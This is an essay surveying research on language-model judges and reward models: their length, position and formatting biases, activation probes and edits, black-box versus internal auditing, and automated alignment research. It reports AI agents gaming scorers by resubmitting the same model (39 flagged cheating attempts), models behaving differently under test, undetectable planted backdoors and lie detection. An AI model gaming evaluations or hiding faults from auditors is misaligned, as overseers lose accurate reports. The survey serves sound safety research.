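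The directions may have only a lower score in common. The procedure keeps only pairs in which the score fell, so the differences include everything that changes inside the judge when it is about to give a lower score. For the note about dissatisfied reviewers, steering worked best at layer 31, almost at the end of the model, where little is left to compute except the score. Fitting a direction to answers that lost points for a real mistake would help settle whether the directions are specific to bias. If that direction controlled the scores just as well, they would not be. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to control the scores, not that the judge normally relies on them.

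The directions can also help predict which scores will be unfair. The researchers measured how far each input lay along the bias directions at every layer, and trained a simple classifier on these measurements to predict whether the cue would lower the answer's score by at least one point. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random case with such a drop above a random case without one. On three benchmarks the classifier had not seen, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A more elaborate classifier did better on benchmarks it had seen but reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

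The comparison with text is uneven because the classifier learned from examples of this particular judge's behavior, while the language model had no training for the task. The new benchmarks also contained the same seven cues, so a program that recognized the cue and remembered how much harm it usually does might also do well. These experiments don't test whether the classifier would notice a different cue.

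### Better predictions from activations than from verdicts

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this with 50 open judges on eight benchmarks. For each judge, they trained two kinds of probe to predict which answer people had preferred. A method called the "logit lens" applies the model's final step to earlier layers to show what verdict the model would give if it stopped at each one. The smaller probe combines these provisional verdicts, while the larger one reads the activations directly.

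The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels, averaged over the 50 judges. The second column gives the results for a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Verdict, both orders averaged | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
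| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU safety preferences | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

On the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, whose designers made the worse answer look better on the surface, the activation probe was right on 84.6% of pairs, while the verdicts averaged over both orders were right less often than random guesses would be. The probe also did much better than averaging on RewardBench 2. But on JudgeBench it was only 0.3 percentage points better than averaging, which doesn't require access to the judge's internals, and on HH-RLHF it was worse.

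The largest gains come where length predicts the human label, so the probes may have learned mostly about length. Always choosing the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of the LLMBar pairs. On RewardBench 2, choosing by length alone does better than either probe.

To test whether the activation probe relied on surface features, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear influence of length and eight other such features before training it on LLMBar. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. About half of its advantage over guessing remained. A probe also scored 68.4% on pairs balanced for length, where the averaged verdict scored 48.2%. So the activations contain information about which answer is better that these surface features don't explain.

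This information may still be specific to the benchmark. A probe trained on some LLMBar pairs can learn what the benchmark's misleading answers have in common, and Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that their method depends on the kind of data. On MT-Bench, the activation probe agreed with the labels more often than human annotators agreed with each other (75.6% and 64.6%), so it may be learning patterns specific to the dataset as well as quality. A probe can also outperform a judge that is usually wrong without finding any hidden knowledge. For example, reversing every averaged verdict on LLMBar would raise accuracy from 45.6% to 54.4%.

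Two further tests had less encouraging results. A probe trained on other judges, without labels from the judge it was applied to, improved agreement by 8 points on LLMBar but lowered it by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2. Reading the activations gave no advantage on two benchmarks with pointwise scoring, where the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer can't be misled by the order of answers or a difference in their length.

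The probes can still be useful when the training and test data are alike. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on LLMBar preferences and measured how often it agreed with human labels on 80 held-out pairs. It agreed on 46.3% of them when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's preferences, and 82.5% when trained on human preferences. The length shortcut could account for part of the probe's gain over the verdicts here too.

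Even a good probe does not show whether the judge used the information the probe found. The judge may have formed the right preference before a surface cue overrode it, or the probe may have combined pieces of information that the judge never combined. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave this question open.

They changed activations in 41 of the judges to see what affects the verdict. Activations copied from a different run began to flip the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, although they could not read the final verdict with the lens until about 91%. For position bias, they looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

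Removing one set of directions changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. The judge's agreement with people stayed the same. A judge can therefore lose a bias without getting better at recognizing the better answer.

Researchers had known about position and length biases for years, but these experiments provide new information about where they arise. They also show how easily an internal explanation can be wrong. A common shortcut estimates each component's importance from its direct contribution to the output. The resulting ranking correlated only 0.31 with the effects of switching components off, because most of the effect passed through other components first.

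### Removing a direction from a reward model

*One Bias After Another* corrects a reward model's length bias by removing one direction from every final-layer activation. This direction is the average activation for verbose solutions to mathematics problems minus the average for concise ones. A standard reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the final-layer activations, so removing the direction is equivalent to adjusting the weights so that moving along it no longer changes the score.

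The repair worked best on the old DeBERTa model, which favored long answers. On RewardBench 2, it cut that model's correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. Skywork-Llama-8B instead penalized solutions for being verbose, and its correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem, the repair raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

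The average accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper reports that the repaired models are statistically no worse than the originals, but its test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The same edit can help one model and harm another. An answer might end with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and a good reward model should prefer high confidence only when the answer is right. Removing the directions for these statements raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.129, though removing only half as much left it almost unchanged. Because removing too much can destroy useful information, a developer needs labeled answers to choose how much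 to remove.

The five models sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't fix this without trade-offs, such as siding less often with users who were right. The paper suggests that the models' activations represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way.

### Suppressing features for formatting

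In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reduce a reward model's preference for formatted text. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text and one without. They then chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. When the reward model ran, they set these features to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest.

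The test was RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. The correct answer has better formatting in the easy part, the wrong answer does in the hard part, and both have the same formatting in the normal part. The table gives accuracy averaged over six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Formatting features suppressed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
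| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Suppressing the features raised accuracy on the hard part by 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy part by 5.1. Accuracy fell on the easy part mostly because good formatting no longer helped the correct answer as much. The normal part is a better measure of the harm from suppression, because formatting can't help either answer there. Accuracy on that part fell in all six models, by about one point on average.

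Much of the bias remained. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three parts, but the gap between the easy and hard parts shrank only from 42 points to about 30. On the hard part, the repaired models still did only slightly better than guessing. Some of the remaining gap may come from other aspects of style, since the method targeted only Markdown.

Reusing the features found in one reward model on another is also risky. Doing so raised the second model's accuracy on the hard part by 28.4 points but lowered its accuracy on the easy part from 91.9% to 54.2%.

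The last row of the table shows an alternative without an autoencoder, in which Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. Accuracy collapsed, and they conclude that a sparse autoencoder is a prerequisite for effective debiasing. But this method subtracts the same amount from every answer, whether or not the answer has formatting. *One Bias After Another* removes only what each activation contains along the direction, and loses less than a point without an autoencoder. The two papers used different biases and benchmarks, so their results don't show which repair is better, but they do suggest that accuracy collapsed because the same amount was subtracted from every answer.

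### Whether inspection has found a bias first

Both repairs started from known biases, length and Markdown, which defined the pairs. *One Bias After Another* reports two biases that it calls new in reward models: a preference for answers in certain positions, and a tendency to reward or penalize the writing style of particular language models. But it found both without looking at the reward models' activations. For style, it compared each answer's score with how typical the answer was of a given model's writing.

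Other recent methods also start from a list made in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains its internal features to represent listed attributes, such as length, sycophancy and confidence. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to study contradictory preferences, but produces the contradictions with preset changes such as paraphrases.

The best counterexample is an older study, Smith and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which examined the inside of a reward model based on GPT-J, an early language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers and collected the 2,000 training pairs with the largest gaps in score. They used a quick approximation to pick the 300 features in a layer that seemed to affect the score most, then switched these off one at a time to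 measure the real effect.

Some features responded to things nobody had asked about. The model penalized web addresses so heavily that it scored an answer with invented ones below an unrelated fact about Paris. It also scored a correct answer higher when the text "Thank you. No problem!" surrounded it. Other features showed that the model penalized "I don't know" and favored "You're right". Favoring "You're right" is a form of sycophancy, which was already well known, but CALM's list of 12 biases includes neither web addresses nor thanks.

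Smith and Brinkmann first inferred the preferences from the features, then confirmed them by writing new answers and watching the scores. The features didn't fully explain the preferences, because switching them off usually closed only part of the gap in score. Features for films and famous people also looked important, but no edit based on them worked.

A commenter on the post asked whether the autoencoders were necessary, since someone could read the highest-scoring answers, notice that many contain thanks, and test the idea by adding thanks to another answer. Another commenter counted strings in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199, so a simple count could have raised the same suspicion. *UNMASK* (2026) supports this objection. It searched the answers in RewardBench 2 for features that predict the human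 choice, and recovered known biases toward length and formatting without inspecting or running a reward model.

The post's author replied that features also reveal accidental changes. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete its final period, and the features would show that this affected the score. He didn't claim that the method was better than reading examples, and he thought that in its current form it was unlikely to find spurious preferences across a large dataset. He blamed some of the strange preferences on a weak model and inconsistent training data, and would have been very surprised to find the same preferences in ChatGPT's reward model.

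Nobody seems to have repeated this exercise on a current judge and found an unlisted bias. One obstacle is that the later layers are harder to describe, and Smith and Brinkmann found less interpretable features there. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first 10 of 32 layers. Those layers are enough for studying formatting, which the model registers early. But in the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied, changing the activations typically began to flip the verdict only after the network's midpoint. A preference about content may therefore form in layers that autoencoders trained on another model describe poorly.

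Researchers can avoid this by building the features into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute the score directly from the features:

*r* = Σ *zᵢwᵢ*

where *zᵢ* is how active feature *i* is and *wᵢ* is its weight. Anyone can sort the weights and look for features that should have no effect on the score. The examples in the paper include reasonable ones, such as features for calculations and for ethical considerations. A feature's name comes from a language model's reading of the texts that activate it, though, so a harmless name could hide a less harmless pattern.

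In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) came close to searching for unlisted biases. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a reward model and ranked the features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept only the 32 with the highest rating. They say this step filters out spurious patterns that separate preferred from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. The discarded features would be a good place to look for unlisted biases.

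## Whether outside testing is enough to rely on a judge

Most people who use a judge send prompts to a hosted model they can't look inside, so they have to decide from its behavior alone whether to trust it. Researchers who study AI audits (independent checks of AI systems) disagree about whether behavior alone is enough. They mostly discuss chatbots and systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring tools, but many of their arguments apply to judges too.

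### The case against

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare an auditor who can only send queries to someone who evaluates software without reading or changing its code. They argue that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Auditors therefore tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off). Work on judges supports this, since Wang and colleagues found a reward model's preference for triple spaces only because of a typo. But their search used only queries, so automation can extend outside testing to inputs no auditor would have thought of.

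Results also depend on how auditors design the inputs. A developer who knows the test can change the system's behavior on the test cases without fixing the fault. This can also happen by accident, and may do so when a judge learns from copies of GPT-4's verdicts with the order of the answers swapped.

Casper and colleagues warn auditors not to rely on a language model's explanation of its own decision, because it often doesn't match the model's actual reasoning. More evidence for this has since come from tests in which some judges' explanations never mentioned the date labels that had changed many of their verdicts.

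Another argument is that queries rarely show how to repair a fault. An auditor who can only query a system can't test its parts separately and so can't tell, for example, whether a bad answer came from the model or from a filter around it. Developers can train the system on examples it got wrong, but this may leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues expected access to internals to allow more precise repairs. For judges, attempts to remove length and formatting biases this way have had mixed results.

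An auditor with access to the weights can also carry out stronger attacks. They can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the system fail. Some of these inputs look like meaningless text, so people would be very unlikely to try them.

A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that there are no others. Casper and colleagues hope that a model's internals can supply some of the missing evidence. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the chatbot doesn't treat the two differently. The same test could rarely show that a judge ignores cues such as length, because its activations almost certainly reveal them whether or not it uses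 them. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple, even when the activations contain the information.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that all publicly known outside audits of leading systems had been black-box. In 2026, however, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

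In experiments, inspection has also seemed less useful for finding unknown faults than Casper and colleagues expected. Behavioral tools helped the investigator most in AuditBench.

Companies often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on weights they can't copy, or having them work on site at the company. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes similar arrangements, including sandboxes and encrypted connections.

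### The case for

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, though they accept that some audits need more. Their main reason is that only the finished model shows how a system behaves. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who reads the data or code may find warning signs but can't be sure how the model will act.

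Queries also need little access and work on any model. An auditor can run them before release, try situations that haven't happened yet, and keep the same test when the developer changes the model's design. For example, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges with a single prompt template.

Cen and Alur go too far when they claim that the results of outside testing are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. A developer could give auditors a different version of the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. They acknowledge part of this problem by listing resistance to manipulation as future work. Even when neither happens, the results only describe how the judge behaves with the inputs and prompt tested. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped far more often on SummEval than on MT-Bench, and some judges became more lenient when the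 prompt mentioned consequences.

Newer papers repeat both positions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that companies are disclosing less about their models, which makes black-box methods more desirable. This is a good reason to improve these methods, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that sampling can't efficiently cover the possible inputs, so the results depend on the techniques an evaluator uses. Casper co-wrote this paper, so it doesn't independently confirm his earlier argument.

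### What access adds in experiments

In a later paper, Cen, Goyal and Ho measured how much access to a model helps an auditor. For three auditing tasks, they trained a small network to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the network could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries lowered the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs contain all the necessary information because the gap depends only on them. Most known biases in judges are also differences between outputs, such as the average score with and without a label, so queries should be enough to measure them too, although Goyal and colleagues didn't test judges.

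Access mattered much more when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer who secretly returned the classifier's output for a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Seeing the numerical score behind each prediction raised the average AUC by 0.08. Access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer another 0.05. Most people who choose a judge for their own work have little reason to expect this kind of deception, but they depend on the provider to keep serving the model they tested.

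In the remaining task, the auditor had to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 labeled transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer.

These auditors had learned from only one kind of lie, in which the model had instructions to deceive. Even with full access and all the training data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. For two of the models, the AUC was close to chance on lies in which the model chose a different answer because the user seemed dangerous. More training data often made the auditors slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the first kind.

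This result weakens the case for using inspection to find unlisted biases. A classifier that detects the internal traces of seven known cues could do just as badly on an eighth. But the result doesn't show that outside testing would do better, because the auditors that were given only text had the same difficulty with unfamiliar lies.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from an assumption and keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The choice of assumption determines who has to provide the evidence. Suppose a developer swaps the order of the answers in 20 pairs and the verdict never changes. The judge passes if the developer started by assuming it was fair. But a judge that flips on 10% of pairs would also pass about 12% of the time, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12.

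A more cautious developer starts by assuming that the judge fails too often, and needs enough clean trials to reject that assumption. If the judge fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, 3,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

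Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many verdicts the developer needs. A judge with that failure rate would make about 1,000 errors in a million verdicts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without an error. Yang and colleagues paid roughly two cents per score, and at that price the trials would cost about $58,000.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials, since a judge that handles a question well once will probably do so again. And the test has to be one that can detect the failure. A judge could keep the same verdicts through 3,000 swaps and still favor its own answers every time.

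The bound is mainly useful for rare and serious faults. Common biases show up in far fewer than 3,000 trials, and the developer can estimate their size directly. Even Claude Opus 4.6, one of the steadiest judges, flipped on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose a judge always fails on a certain kind of answer, which makes up one in 100,000 of the answers the test draws from. The developer has a 97% chance of seeing no such failures in 3,000 trials. If that kind of answer later makes up a tenth of the judge's work, the failure rate will be at least 10%, a hundred times the bound. Cen and Alur make the more general point that an audit needs a model of how the evidence arises, such as an assumed distribution of inputs.

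A theoretical result also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant flaws that no practical number of queries would reveal.

### Training a model against the judge

A judge's inputs can change for ordinary reasons, such as a new group of users. The change is more harmful when developers train a model against the judge, because the model learns to write whatever scores well. That includes bad answers that the judge scores too high, but not good answers that it scores too low. A random sample of ordinary answers therefore becomes a poor guide to how often the judge will be wrong.

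The effect can be large even without much training. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is bad but contains a trick that makes the judge give it the top score. If a developer samples 64 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, at least one answer will contain the trick 6.2% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.062), and the judge will choose it. Selection therefore raises the error rate from 0.1% to 6.2%.

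If the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, about 6.2% of its new answers may contain the trick. Sampling 64 of these and choosing the best would then select an answer with the trick about 98% of the time. Real training is more complicated, and a developer might notice the trick before then. But the example shows why a low error rate before training is a poor predictor of the error rate afterward.

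Random errors in a scorer can be enough for this to happen, even without a consistent bias. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to make small language models behave better. Programs and model judges scored the results. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues warn that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 scores will tend to be too high, because it is partly due to luck.

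Developers can reduce the problem by testing the judge on the trained model's latest answers throughout training. The 3/*n* bound then applies to those answers, but only until the model changes again. Developers can also use a separate measure that has no influence on training. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents for this reason, and found that improvements from optimizing against a single benchmark did not carry over to others. A separate measure helps less if it shares the original judge's faults, as another judge from the same family might.

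### From judges to alignment research

A popular idea in and around the leading AI companies is to have AI systems do alignment research, work on making AI systems act as people intend. Some of this research may depend on reasoning that people can't follow. People would then have to rely on the research without understanding it, as they now rely on language-model judges.

The history of judges could support two opposite views of this plan. One is that people can safely use a component they don't understand once they have measured its faults. For example, a developer can cancel out GPT-4's preference for the first answer by asking in both orders, without knowing why it had that preference. The other is that people discover a component's faults only after they have started to rely on it. AlpacaEval was already ranking models when Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a developer could exploit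 its preference for length. Both views are inferences, because the literature on automated alignment research cited here doesn't use judges as a precedent.

Measurement made judges safer to use, though much of it came late. The delay was tolerable because a leaderboard's designers can correct the leaderboard the following year. Whether judges are an encouraging precedent therefore depends partly on whether people could recover from a similar mistake in alignment research.

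*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe to use. The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, because it depends on questions that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one.

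People make mistakes about such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training an agent to win human approval leaves the errors reviewers tend to miss, just as training against a judge favors outputs that exploit the judge's errors. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.

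They also worry that the evidence may be less independent than it looks. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but all share one assumption. If each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If every error comes from the shared assumption, the chance is still 20%. Agents trained against the same reward model can have this problem because they inherit its biases.

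In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) goes further and says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. This argument shows that people can't avoid the problem entirely, but it doesn't show that they would do the last piece badly. The paper accepts that some automated process is better than none if companies go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

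### The best current evidence for automation

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are more encouraging. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for each of ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and tried them on a small model with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

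For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The agents had an advantage, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, and the released version scored 72%. But Sonnet chose the data to raise this audit score, so the 65% is not an independent check.

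These results support relying on AI research when people can measure success, but they don't test whether people can rely on research they don't understand. Chen and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand and check the methods, so the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before each attempt, and a monitor rejected the attempt if the code did something materially different. They caution that their results may not apply to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, so they largely agree with Bowkis and colleagues about which tasks are safer to automate.

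The same model that ran the agents also approved their code and confirmed suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it would not recognize as cheating. There may therefore have been more attempts than the 39 that were flagged.

### Where judges are a weak precedent

Language-model judges are unusually easy to test because each verdict takes little compute. A tester can ask for thousands of verdicts, change one detail and ask again. A proposed solution to alignment might be harder to test because it could be a single long argument. If the agent that wrote it repeated the work, it could produce a different argument, and trying the solution on the powerful system it was meant for could be dangerous.

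Some of the questions put to judges, such as those in JudgeBench, also have known correct answers, so testers can measure a judge's accuracy as well as its consistency. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about how to align a system more capable than any that exists, so testers can't measure a judge's accuracy on those questions this way.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Researchers could give agents problems that people have already solved, provided the solutions appeared too late to be in the agents' training data. They could also study how well non-experts supervise agents on tasks that only experts can check. Either method would provide something like an answer key. But agents that do well on solved problems might still fail on unsolved ones, for the same reason that 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence about a different kind of input.

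Some behavioral tests of judges would carry over more directly to an agent that assesses a body of evidence. Testers can change the order of the papers or their authors' names and see whether the agent's conclusion changes. A change would be a clear warning, but a stable conclusion would be much weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent that called every system safe would pass the same test.
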